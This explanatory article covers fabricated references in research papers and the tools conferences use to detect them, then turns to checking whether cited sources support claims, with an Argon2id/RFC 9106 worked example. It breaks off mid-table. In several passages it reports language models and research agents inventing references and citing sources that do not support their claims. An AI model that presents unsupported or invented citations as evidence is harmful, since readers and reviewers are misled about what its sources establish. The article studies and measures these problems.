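USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, rejected 21 of the 1,181 papers in the first submission cycle for its 2026 meeting because they cited work that does not exist. The Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC) rejected 8 of its 408 submissions for 2025 for the same reason. These were desk rejections, made by the chairs before reviewers read the papers. Stringhini and Blackburn give both figures in *Is This the Real Life?*, which describes Hallucinator, the program they used to screen the ACSAC papers. At ICWSM, a social computing conference, they found fabricated references in 11 of 298 submissions, about twice the rate at either security conference.

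Two other large security conferences, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS, have also begun to desk-reject such papers. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 treats hallucinated citations as research misconduct, which the organisers may report to the authors' institutions in serious cases. Because of these penalties, a false alarm could seriously harm an innocent author.

### One paper in twenty, or one in sixty?

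Some fabricated references get past reviewers. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the final versions of papers accepted at USENIX Security and three machine learning conferences. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two likely hallucinated references. GhostCite counted papers with even one bad reference, but its figure for the same year was lower, at 1.61%, or about one in sixty.

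The two studies define a bad reference differently. Russinovich and colleagues ignore wrong years and venues, but they count a reference as bad if it has a real title and a substantially wrong author list. GhostCite's program accepted any reference whose title matched, so it missed references that added invented co-authors to real papers, an error language models often make.

This difference probably explains only part of the gap. In a test of Hallucinator described below, at most 46 of 107 bad references had the right title and the wrong authors. Ignoring those would leave at least 61, so counting author errors less than doubled the total. Other differences must matter too. GhostCite counted only references that people had looked for by hand, whereas Russinovich and colleagues call theirs "likely" hallucinations. GhostCite's figure is also an average over eight conferences.

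*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (1.1%). Hallucinator later found 36 more bad references in 50 papers from GPTZero's list, which suggests that GPTZero could have missed other papers altogether and that its count may be too low.

But one in twenty may be too high. The USENIX Security chairs rejected only 1.8% of submissions for 2026, and unreviewed papers should contain at least as many fabrications as published ones. Authors may have become more careful since, or the chairs may have overlooked wrong author lists. Some of the "likely" hallucinations may also be false alarms.

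Hallucinated references also appear outside computer science. A 2026 audit of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

### Hallucinator, step by step

Hallucinator takes a PDF and returns a list of suspicious references in five steps.

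1. **Extraction.** The program reads the text of the PDF and splits the bibliography into separate references. It has rules for 20 reference formats and rejoins words that a line break has split.
2. **Lookup.** It searches for each reference in up to nine sources. Eight are bibliographic databases, including DBLP, Crossref and arXiv. The ninth is a web search, and the program labels anything it finds only there as weaker evidence.
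3. **Comparison.** The title and the set of authors must both match. The program does not compare years or venues, partly because one conference can have several names.
4. **Identifiers.** If the reference includes a DOI or an arXiv number, the program checks where it leads. Stringhini and Blackburn found that hallucinated references often carry the number of a different paper.
5. **Human review.** A person examines each flagged reference, with the help of a ready-made link to Google Scholar. The program cannot search Google Scholar itself because Google blocks automated queries.

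Claude Code wrote nearly all of the program, but the program makes its decisions without using a language model. It checked the 9,777 references in the 187 papers at the NDSS 2026 security conference in 22 minutes.

Stringhini and Blackburn tested it on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found 100 fabricated references. Hallucinator flagged 172 of the 2,649 references it extracted. It could not find 103 of them, and for the other 69 it found the title with different authors. The researchers confirmed 107 of the 172 as hallucinated, which is a precision of 62%. The other 65 were false alarms:

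| Cause | False alarms |
|---|---|
| The work was real but missing from the sources, such as an old paper or a dataset | 10 |
| The program misread the PDF or failed to match what it had read, for instance when a journal's name ran into the title | 32 |
| The database listed different authors from the reference | 23 |

In eight of the last 23 cases, a database had returned a record with no authors. Another six references were to the GPT-4 and DeepSeek reports, which often appear under the company's name instead of the researchers' names. Chapters in edited books also caused problems, because a reference or a record may name the book's editor instead of the chapter's author.

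Before the test, authors had corrected 26 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list. Hallucinator flagged 71 of the remaining 74 and misread the titles of the other three. The test doesn't measure how many fabricated references both programs missed.

People who review the flags can also make mistakes. One of Stringhini and Blackburn's examples of a non-existent paper suggested by ChatGPT is *AVATAR: A Framework to Support Dynamic Security Analysis of Embedded Systems' Firmwares*. But Zaddach and colleagues published a paper with exactly that title at NDSS in 2014. ChatGPT had given the wrong authors, conference and year, so the reference was garbled rather than fabricated.

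### When the PDF is the problem

Mistakes in reading PDFs can far outnumber real fabrications. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models led to no source. In November, İlter withdrew that figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

The new count came from the papers' source files. The first program had worked from PDFs and had often attached neighbouring text to a DOI, which made a valid identifier look invented. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 references it had classed as phantoms turned out to be fabricated.

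İlter calls nine of the 13 fabricated references chimeric, because they combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites the paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its own answers. The arXiv number is correct, but the authors are invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added to the end. A program that checked only whether the arXiv number existed would have accepted the reference.

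An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. Another five were among 138 references that the program could not find, most of which were real papers, web pages or damaged entries. İlter had to read the references to tell the five from the rest.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, similarly found that most of the suspicious references had mismatched details or were valid variants, but 30 references in 14 papers were hallucinated. At the field's SIGCSE conference in 2026, 2.3% of papers had at least one hallucinated reference.

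### Three checkers that use language models

A language model can help a checker cope with untidy references and search more widely, although it can also introduce mistakes of its own.

*Phantom References* uses a program called RefChecker. Russinovich describes its three stages in the documentation, *RefChecker*. The first stage uses fixed rules and five bibliographic databases. It flags references that are in none of the databases, that have a broken link, or whose DOI or arXiv number leads to another paper. It also flags a reference with three or more authors if fewer than 60% of them match.

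In the second stage, a language model searches the web for each flagged reference. It has to find a page devoted to the cited work, and a mention in another work's bibliography doesn't count. If the model finds such a page, the third stage compares the reference with it, so the program doesn't rely on the model's judgment alone. The verdict is that a hallucination is likely, uncertain or unlikely.

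RefChecker's documentation gives no error rates, but its sample output shows how strictly the program can compare names. It flags the first author of one reference as wrong because the paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database has "Thang Luong", who is the same person. The program lists this as an error in the reference, not as a hallucination, and a conference would have to keep the two categories separate.

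Li and colleagues built the checker, CiteTracer. One of them, Zhiqiang Lin, is also a programme chair of ACM CCS 2026. A model reads each reference from an image of the page and from the extracted text. The program then looks in a store of known references, follows any links, queries eight bibliographic databases and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as it finds a full match. It decides most cases by fixed rules and uses language models for the rest.

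CiteTracer labels each reference "real", "hallucinated" or "potential", the last meaning that a person should check it. Potential references include those that use a nickname, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", and those to sources that the databases don't cover. When Li and colleagues replaced the specialised judges with one general judge, the program largely lost its ability to recognise this group.

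*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar design with only two verdicts, real or fake. The program also stores references it has already verified, and it immediately accepts a new reference if its similarity score against a stored one exceeds 0.92. This saves time, but a reference with a small invented change might get through.

| | Hallucinator | RefChecker | CiteTracer | CiteAudit |
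|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Fixed rules, then a person | Fixed rules, then a model with web search | Fixed rules, then specialised models | A model that compares the reference with search results |
| Test data | 50 NeurIPS papers | Not given | 2,450 references, real or deliberately altered; 957 from rejected papers | 6,086 references, real or deliberately altered; 3,356 from actual papers |
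| Bad references caught | 71 of 74 on GPTZero's list | Not given | 99.8% of altered ones; 97.1% from rejected papers | 97.1% of altered ones; 95.1% from actual papers |
| Sound references flagged as bad | 2.6% | Not given | 3.3%, or 6.8% from PDFs | 3.8%, or 5.2% in actual papers |
| Speed or cost | 7.4 references a second | About $0.04 a paper | 0.5 references a second | 0.9 references a second |

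CiteTracer's overall accuracy on the first set was 97.6% when it read bibliography files and 96.1% when it read PDFs. CiteAudit's was 96.6% on altered references and 94.9% on references from actual papers. These scores are not directly comparable, because the tests contain different errors in different proportions.

CiteTracer's second test set contained only references that conference chairs had already identified as fabricated. The results show that the program can find errors the chairs could find, but they don't measure false alarms.

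Li and colleagues also tested Hallucinator on their altered references, and it caught only about a quarter of them. Hallucinator doesn't compare years, venues or details such as page numbers, which made up nearly half of the alterations, but it also missed at least half of the altered titles, authors and identifiers. It wrongly flagged 3% of the correct references when it read a bibliography file and 17% when it extracted them from PDFs. A conference that asked authors for their bibliography files could avoid many of these false alarms.

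Running time and price are unlikely to decide which tool to use. If USENIX Security's 1,181 submissions had as many references as the average NDSS paper, there would be about 62,000 to check. Hallucinator would take a little over two hours and CiteTracer about a day and a half, while RefChecker would cost about $47. CiteAudit's developers price their main model at $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. An individual author can check up to 500 references a day for free with CiteAudit's web version, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

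### Ten fabricated references in 10,000

A checker that rarely makes a mistake can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the papers at a conference contain 10,000 references, slightly more than at NDSS 2026, and ten are fabricated. The checker catches all ten but also flags 0.4% of the 9,990 real references, which is about 40. A person has to review about 50 flagged references, of which only ten are fabricated, so the precision is about 20%.

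In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *r* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of sound references that it flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When fabrications are rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1 and the result depends mainly on how *p* compares with *f*. In the example, sound references outnumber fabricated ones by 999 to one, so even a tiny error rate on the sound ones produces more false flags than there are fabrications. The checker already catches every fabrication, so better detection cannot help.

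The table applies the false-alarm rates measured in the tests to the same 10,000 references. The checker is again assumed to catch all ten fabrications.

| Sound references flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 20% |
| 2.6% (Hallucinator, NeurIPS papers) | About 260 | 4% |
| 3.3% (CiteTracer, bibliography files) | About 330 | 3% |
| 5.2% (CiteAudit, actual papers) | About 520 | 2% |

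Hallucinator's measured precision of 62% was much higher than in the example because the tool was tested on 50 papers in which GPTZero had already found fabrications. About 4% of the references in those papers were bad, 40 times the share in the example.

CiteAudit's precision also fell when fake references were rarer, from 94.7% in a test where 41% of the references were fake to 74.9% in one where 14% were. If the false-alarm rate had stayed the same, precision would still have fallen to about 80%. The rest of the drop came from a higher rate of false alarms on references from actual papers.

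One fabrication in 1,000 references is a realistic rate for the example, since İlter found slightly more than that. Kim and colleagues assume 2%. At that rate, the checker that flags 0.4% of sound references would have a precision of 84%. A conference should therefore ask what fabrication rate a precision figure is based on before relying on it.

The false alarms would also be spread over many papers. If the checker wrongly flagged 0.4% of sound references, a paper with 52 sound references, the NDSS average, would have about a 19% chance of at least one flag and about a 2% chance of two or more. At Hallucinator's rate of 2.6%, about three quarters of papers with only sound references would have at least one flag. These estimates assume that false alarms are independent, but an unusual PDF can cause several in the same paper.

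A precision of 20% is good enough if a person makes the decision. Checking 50 flagged references at two minutes each takes less than two hours, but checking 530 takes almost 18 hours, and the reviewer may become careless. Rejecting papers automatically would be indefensible in either case.

### Can a chatbot check references?

Kim and colleagues gave 12 language models without search tools 1,119 references, some real and some fabricated or altered, and asked which were sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of the sound references but caught less than half of the bad ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad ones but also flagged 70% of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the best balances, catching 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagging 16% of the sound ones.

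The wording of the question changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% of older papers, apparently because it classified unfamiliar titles as invented.

Search tools did not solve this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search tools caught 99% of the bad references but wrongly flagged 43% of the sound ones. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check the uncertain ones.

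They tried a version of this in which their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, passed only unclear cases to a model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this version caught 99% of the bad references and flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. But they had developed the program alongside the test, so they regard this result as a best case. When they stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations, the ranking of the checkers changed.

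Shi and colleagues found that a good test result may not carry over to actual papers. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 valid references in their first test set, but 48% of those in their second. When they investigated such results using chatbots' web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to.

Stringhini and Blackburn tested whether models can correct their own references. They had OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each write a survey paper on abuse in online social networks, then told them to double-check the result and fix any references that did not exist.

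| Model | References | Hallucinated at first | Hallucinated after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53 | 3 | 1 |

Codex fixed one reference but introduced a new hallucination. Each model had only one attempt, and newer versions have replaced both, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Models corrected their references much more successfully in the earlier tests, which used bibliographic records and a link checker. A model that only rereads its bibliography may have no new evidence to work from.

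An author could also give a model access to Hallucinator. Stringhini and Blackburn recognise that this would help people hide their use of AI, but they would still welcome it. If every reference led to a real source, readers could at least compare the source with the claim.

### Missing records and misleading ones

Security papers cite many documents that bibliographic databases don't cover well, such as technical reports, standards and product manuals. Stringhini and Blackburn found that technical reports were often in none of their nine sources, and that some publishers in law and the social sciences were missing too. A database can also be down when the chairs need it, as happened with OpenAlex, one of the nine, on the day of a conference deadline.

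For security papers, a checker could also search the catalogues of RFCs, standards and CVE records. A paper's absence from DBLP is some evidence of fabrication, but this doesn't apply to product manuals, which DBLP doesn't cover. The program therefore has to identify the type of source before interpreting a failed search.

Conversely, a search can return a record of a work that does not exist. While reviewing flags, Stringhini and Blackburn found some hallucinated references on Google Scholar. The entries had no PDF, and the papers that cited them were themselves AI-generated and had reached Google Scholar through arXiv. A reviewer who treats any search result as proof would accept such a reference. RefChecker's requirement for a page devoted to the work helps here, and a reviewer can apply the same rule by opening the paper.

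An invented package name can also become real if someone registers it, as happened with some of the names in the 2026 test. The name then passes an existence check, so a registry listing alone is not enough reason to install a package.

Dates help in both cases. If a package first appeared after the model recommended it, the recommendation cannot have been based on that package. The same is true of a web page or paper that is newer than the text citing it, although the author may have seen an earlier draft. A reader should also check who published the source and whether the supposed authors list it among their own work. At ICWSM, one hallucinated title was so plausible that the chair named as its author had to look through their own publications to confirm they had not written it.

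### Should one false reference sink a paper?

Stringhini and Blackburn argue that conferences must reject any paper with a hallucinated reference. In their view, nobody can trust the rest of such a paper, and reviewers should not have to validate text that an AI wrote. They also oppose letting authors replace the reference, because the AI-generated claim attached to it would remain. They have seen related-work sections with one or more paragraphs in which every reference was hallucinated.

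In 2026, ACL, a conference on language processing, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because they cited work that did not exist. A program flagged possible problems, and experts then confirmed them. The chairs said it did not matter whether a person or a model had written the reference. The authors have to resubmit their papers through the normal process.

Fortune (2026) reported that, under long-standing academic norms, even one fabricated citation is in principle grounds for rejection. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, the preprint server arXiv may ban authors for a year, but only with "incontrovertible evidence".

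The organisers of NeurIPS took a milder view of the papers on GPTZero's list, saying that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Their statement is quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post whose title mocks their position. An author may have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it only to format the reference. This is plausible for many of the papers, since *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) found that 92% of them had only one or two fabricated citations.

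Li and colleagues also warn against treating a bibliographic error as evidence of intentional misconduct. Some errors do not come from a language model. For example, a "cite" button probably supplied the wrong title that appeared in 16 papers. A rule without exceptions could lead a conference to reject years of sound work because of a mistake in someone else's database.

Neither side offers evidence on whether papers with a false reference also contain more errors in their results. The case for rejection is strongest when a paper has several references that do not exist, as all eight of the rejected ACSAC papers did. Several independent slips are unlikely, and the authors cannot have read sources that do not exist. A single reference that lists the wrong co-authors for a real paper is a much weaker reason to reject, because the citing authors may have read the paper and let a program write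 the entry.

Before deciding, the chairs could ask the authors for a copy of the source and the passage that supports their claim. Someone who has read the work can usually supply both within a day. This would have been manageable for the 21 papers at USENIX Security, but much harder for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 600 flagged submissions. A conference of that size could start with the papers that have only one suspicious reference, because those are the most likely to be rejected by mistake.

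## Checking that a source supports the claim

Existence checkers such as the one Shi and colleagues built test whether a source exists, not whether it supports the claim, so a support check has to follow. Onweller and colleagues also showed that the weak point of recent models is citing sources that support their claims. They tested general questions, and most other evidence on support comes from medicine, so rates of support could differ for security answers.

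### The check in five steps

The procedure is the same for a person and a program:

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself. Each claim also has to name its subject. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a reference follows the single word "tallest", which a checker has to expand to "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world".
2. Pair each claim with the source cited for it.
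3. Find the passage in the source that comes closest to the claim, and read the text around it.
4. Choose a verdict. The passage may support the claim, support part of it, contradict it or be silent on it.
5. Compare the scope and conditions, including the product, version, settings and date, and how strongly each text puts the point. Then look for exceptions elsewhere in the source.

If the source supports only part of the claim, the citation is still unsupported, although narrowing the sentence may be enough to repair it.

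Pairing claims with sources is hard because a reference at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or all of them. Onweller and colleagues applied such a reference to every preceding sentence that had none of its own. This can count a claim as unsupported when the writer never meant the source to cover it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, instead tested every claim against every source in the answer, and accepted the claim if any source supported it. This rule is more generous because it can accept a claim even when a reader who follows the nearest reference would open the wrong page.

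### Argon2id and RFC 9106

Suppose a model writes, "Argon2id with the library's default settings resists GPU password cracking (RFC 9106)." A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that the site can recompute at login but nobody can directly reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Graphics processors (GPUs) speed this up by trying many guesses at once. Argon2id makes each guess use a large block of memory, which limits how many a GPU can try at once.

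The claim doesn't name the library, so the checker first has to find out which one it means. One candidate is argon2-cffi, a Python library. According to argon2-cffi's *Choosing Parameters*, most users will probably be fine with the defaults, and the library also includes both of the RFC's recommended settings as ready-made profiles. Since version 21.2.0, its defaults have matched the second profile.

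*RFC 9106* gives two general recommendations and some suggestions for particular uses. A pass is one sweep through the memory, and a lane is a chain of computation that can run alongside others.

| Settings for Argon2id | Passes | Memory | Lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9106, first recommended option | 1 | 2 GiB | 4 |
| RFC 9106, second recommended option | 3 | 64 MiB | 4 |
| RFC 9106, suggestion for a frontend login server | Not given | 1 GiB | 4 |
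| argon2-cffi defaults since version 21.2.0 | 3 | 64 MiB | 4 |
| argon2-cffi defaults before that | 2 | 100 MiB | 8 |

The model's sentence contains at least three claims, and RFC 9106 gives each a different level of support:

| Claim | Closest passage in RFC 9106 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The library's defaults are three passes over 64 MiB | None, because the RFC does not cover this library | Silent |
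| These settings are suitable for hashing passwords | Sections 4 and 7.4, which recommend them if memory is short | Supports, with a condition |
| These settings make guessing on a GPU expensive | Section 7.4, in a remark about the 2 GiB option | Partly supports |

The last claim matters most to a reader. Biryukov and colleagues never mention GPUs. In section 7.4, they write that the 2 GiB option "maximizes adversarial costs on dedicated brute-force hardware". They don't say this about the 64 MiB option, which they suggest for "memory-constrained environments", although they call both options "uniformly safe" in section 4.

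A GPU with 24 GiB of memory could hold 12 guesses at a time under the first option and 384 under the second. Each guess under the second option also fills less than a tenth as much memory in total (three passes over 64 MiB, compared with one over 2 GiB). Attackers can save memory by doing extra computation, but this matters much less than the choice of option. According to the RFC, the best such attack reduces the product of chip area and time by a factor of about 2.1 with one pass and 1.33 with several.

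The claim that the library's defaults "resist" attack needs a number, and the RFC doesn't give one for any GPU. That doesn't show the defaults are weak. Resistance also depends on the password. Biryukov and colleagues intend the frontend server setting to take half a second per hash on two processor cores. At that speed, an attacker with one such machine could try the 10,000 most common passwords against a stolen hash in about 83 minutes.

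RFC 9106 does support part of a narrower sentence: "The defaults of argon2-cffi match the second option in RFC 9106, which is for systems with little memory." The rest can be checked only in the library's documentation, so the sentence needs two references. For the claim about GPUs, a reproducible cracking test would be better evidence than either document.

A hurried checker could also reach the wrong verdict by reading a genuine passage out of context. The RFC's introduction describes the memory access of Argon2i, a different variant, as "preferred for password hashing". This seems to contradict the choice of Argon2id, but the rest of the paragraph and section 4 explain why Argon2id is the primary variant.

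Programmers make similar mistakes. Go project's *[crypto] argon2* (2026) is a June 2026 review thread about a newcomer's proposal to update the RFC 9106 recommendations in Go's Argon2 package. The old comment cited section 7.3 for advice to use one pass and as much memory as possible, but that section supports the single pass and recommends no amount of memory. The new comment cites section 4 and gives both recommended options.

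### Citation precision and recall

Researchers mostly use two measures to score a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support, and it is unrelated to the precision of a reference checker.

citation recall = statements with full support / all statements that need a source

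citation precision = citations that help to support their statement / all citations

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, made these definitions exact enough for a program to apply. A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and its sources, joined into one text, fully support it, and 0 otherwise. A citation scores 0 for precision if its statement scored 0 for recall, or if its source can't fully support the statement alone and the statement's other sources can.

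The following answer has five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Sources | What the sources establish | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | All of it | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2 | B and C | Half each | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| 3 | D and E | D all of it, E nothing | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
| 4 | F | Half of it | 0 | F: 0 |
| 5 | None | Nothing | 0 | No citation |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also combines the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

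F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 / (0.67 + 0.60) ≈ 63%

The rule misses partial support, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Source F scores the same as source E, although F supports half of its statement and E supports none of its own. Even if E had confirmed half of statement 3, it would still have scored 0, because D alone was enough to support the statement.

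Other researchers use the same words for looser or stricter tests. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, accepts a citation if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. Sources A, B, C, D and F pass that test, so precision is 83%. If each source had to support the whole statement alone, only A and D would pass, and precision would be 33%. The same answer can score 33%, 67% or 83%, depending on the definition.

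Definitions of recall also differ. Gao and colleagues count every sentence, reasoning that nearly all model-written sentences need a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* first uses a judge model to decide whether an uncited sentence makes a factual claim, ignoring introductions and summaries.

*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing search chatbots and research agents, adds a measure called citation thoroughness. This is the number of accurate citations in an answer divided by the number it could have included, given its sources. In the worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. Ten accurate citations were possible, so thoroughness is 40%. For a reader, low thoroughness is usually a smaller problem than low accuracy, since one good source can be enough for a claim.

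An answer can also earn a better score with trivial citations. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer attaches five references to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to the length of the coma. Adding three trivial statements to the answer in the table, each with one good source, would raise recall from 60% to 75% and precision from 67% to 78% without correcting any errors.

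### From supplied passages to research agents

ALCE, a test by Gao and colleagues, contains 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each of three existing collections. The 2023 models usually received a question with a few 100-word passages and had to write an answer that cited them. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, calculated the scores. The results below are for ChatGPT on one of the collections, whose questions are ambiguous and have several short answers.

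| Method | Expected answers found | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five passages supplied | 40.4% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Five passages supplied, best of four attempts | 40.2% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| No passages supplied, references added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Without passages, ChatGPT found almost as many of the expected answers, but its citation recall fell by nearly two thirds, which a test of correct answers alone would have missed. On a second collection, made up of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, about half the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. These figures are now out of date, but later researchers have kept the method of having one model judge another's citations.

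Wu and colleagues checked citations in medical answers with a framework called SourceCheckup. They took 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five models answered the questions with links to sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and judged whether the linked pages supported them.

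GPT-4 with web search did best. Its links nearly always worked (99.2%), but they supported only 69.4% of its statements and fully supported only 54.3% of its answers. More than a fifth of its answers gave no source, which lowered both support figures. At least two thirds of its answers with sources were probably fully supported. The other four models had no search, and their links supported 14% to 42% of their statements.

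GPT-4 with search gave fully supported answers to close to 80% of questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but to around 30% of those from Reddit. Wu and colleagues explain that a single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, whereas the Reddit questions need several. Many security questions resemble the Reddit ones. The Argon2id claim, for example, needs both a specification and a library's documentation.

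To test GPT-4 as a judge, Wu and colleagues had three doctors assess 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while pairs of doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time. The higher figure doesn't necessarily make GPT-4 the better judge, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81%, 85% and 88% of the time, an average of about 85%, so it performed about as well as another doctor would have.

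The doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had classed as unsupported, and agreed with it on 105 of them. If GPT-4 was rarely wrong when it rejected a statement, many of its disagreements with the doctors may have been statements it wrongly accepted, and the true rate of support would then be lower than 69.4%. This is only a possibility, because the two samples came from different versions of GPT-4's answers.

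For research agents, Onweller and colleagues found that more searching went with worse support. They capped the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two agents could make, and measured how often the cited pages supported the claims:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

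At least 92% of the links worked and were on the right subject at every setting. Onweller and colleagues suggest that an agent with many sources mixes up what each one contains. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. An agent that has read more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support. The published results don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

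Support rates varied as much between models as between search limits. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest of the commercial models, at 38.9%. GPT-5 Mini also produced the most citations, so a long list of references is no reason to trust a report.

There is much less evidence about security answers. Woo (2026), in *Hallucinations at the Firewall*, calls the subject underexplored and plans to test models on vulnerability assessment and malware analysis, but has no results yet. The support check in the 2023 test of ChatGPT and Bard covered only about 60 pages. Neither that sample nor the medical results can show how often sources support the claims in current security answers. Security claims may be harder to support than general ones because they often depend on a particular version or setting.

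### How a judge model can go wrong

A judge model may have learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. For example, many web pages say that Argon2id resists GPUs. A judge trained on these pages could accept RFC 9106 as support because the claim sounds right, without noticing that the RFC does not mention GPUs.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. It agreed with the doctors on 88% of the pairs from its own answers and 89% of those from Claude 2.1, so it did not appear to favour its own. However, the Claude sample had only 100 pairs, and a judge that favours no model can still make the same factual errors as the models it judges.

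Deleting the supporting passage from a copy of the source and running the check again can show whether a judge relies on memory. If the verdict is still "supports" and no other passage makes the same point, the judge did not get it from the source.

Several judges may be more accurate than one. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a "jury" of language models can reliably replicate physicians' judgement of whether a clinical summary contains the facts it should. If three judges are each right 88% of the time, their majority verdict is right 96% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 88% when they always make the same errors. The accuracy of a jury of models trained on much the same web pages is probably between these figures.

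A judge can also make errors when it sees only part of a long document. Onweller and colleagues gave their judge only the first 5,000 characters of each page when it assessed relevance, and do not say whether the test of support used the same limit. The first 5,000 characters of RFC 9106 end long before the recommendations in section 4, so a judge checking a claim about those recommendations would wrongly conclude that the RFC doesn't address it. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full text and left out sources that were too long for it, about 1% of the total.

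Splitting a document into short passages avoids the limit but can separate a sentence from its conditions. For example, according to one sentence in section 7.2 of RFC 9106, the number of passes "MUST exceed" a value that depends on the memory size. The paragraph is about attacks on Argon2i, but the sentence doesn't name it. A judge that saw only this sentence could wrongly conclude that the RFC forbids its own first recommendation for Argon2id.

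A table row can also lose its meaning when a program extracts it without its heading. If the judge sees only "3, 64 MiB, 4", it can't tell passes from lanes. A passage may also depend on another section, as with the exceptions to forward secrecy in TLS 1.3. A checker should therefore retrieve the heading, the surrounding paragraphs and any section the passage refers to.

Agreement between sources can also mislead a judge that searches the web. The argon2-cffi guide calls RFC 9106 an "official Internet standard", but the RFC's status note describes it as informational and outside the standards track. Debian, a Linux operating system, hosts a copy of the guide, so finding the phrase on both sites is not independent confirmation. The safest course is to trace the statement to the organisation that would know, in this case the RFC's publisher.

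In a multi-agent system, an error can enter before the final answer is written. One agent may read a page and summarise it, and another may write the report from the summary but cite the page. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes comparing each agent's output with its input, which includes checking whether the agent passed on the right references. This can show developers which agent to fix. The method assumes that the input is faithful to the original sources, so a complete check must also compare the first agent's summaries with the original pages.

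### Support and actual use

A source can support a claim even if the model did not use it, and a support check cannot detect this. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of whether a document influenced an answer, one of which is to change the relevant fact in the document, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. For the Argon2id claim, a tester could change 64 MiB to 96 MiB in a copy of the RFC and see whether the model still answered 64 MiB.

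The other is their test on Command R+, in which they planted a few words of the model's answer in a document that did not support it. The model cited the altered text in 12% of cases when the document was random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant without citing it. Matching words therefore had the most effect in documents that already looked suitable.

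Once a reader has opened the source and found the supporting passage, it matters little whether the model used that source to produce the claim, since the passage is evidence either way. It matters more for claims that nobody checks, because a model that attaches sources to claims it produced without them will eventually attach one that doesn't support the claim.

A support check can also miss what an answer leaves out. An agent might read one source that praises a setting and another that warns against it, then cite only the first, and each citation in its report would pass. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, record how the evidence bears on the claim, and show contradictions. A reader could then see both the praise and the warning. The links would still need checking, because an agent can misdescribe its evidence.

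### What the safeguards cost and miss

| Safeguard | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
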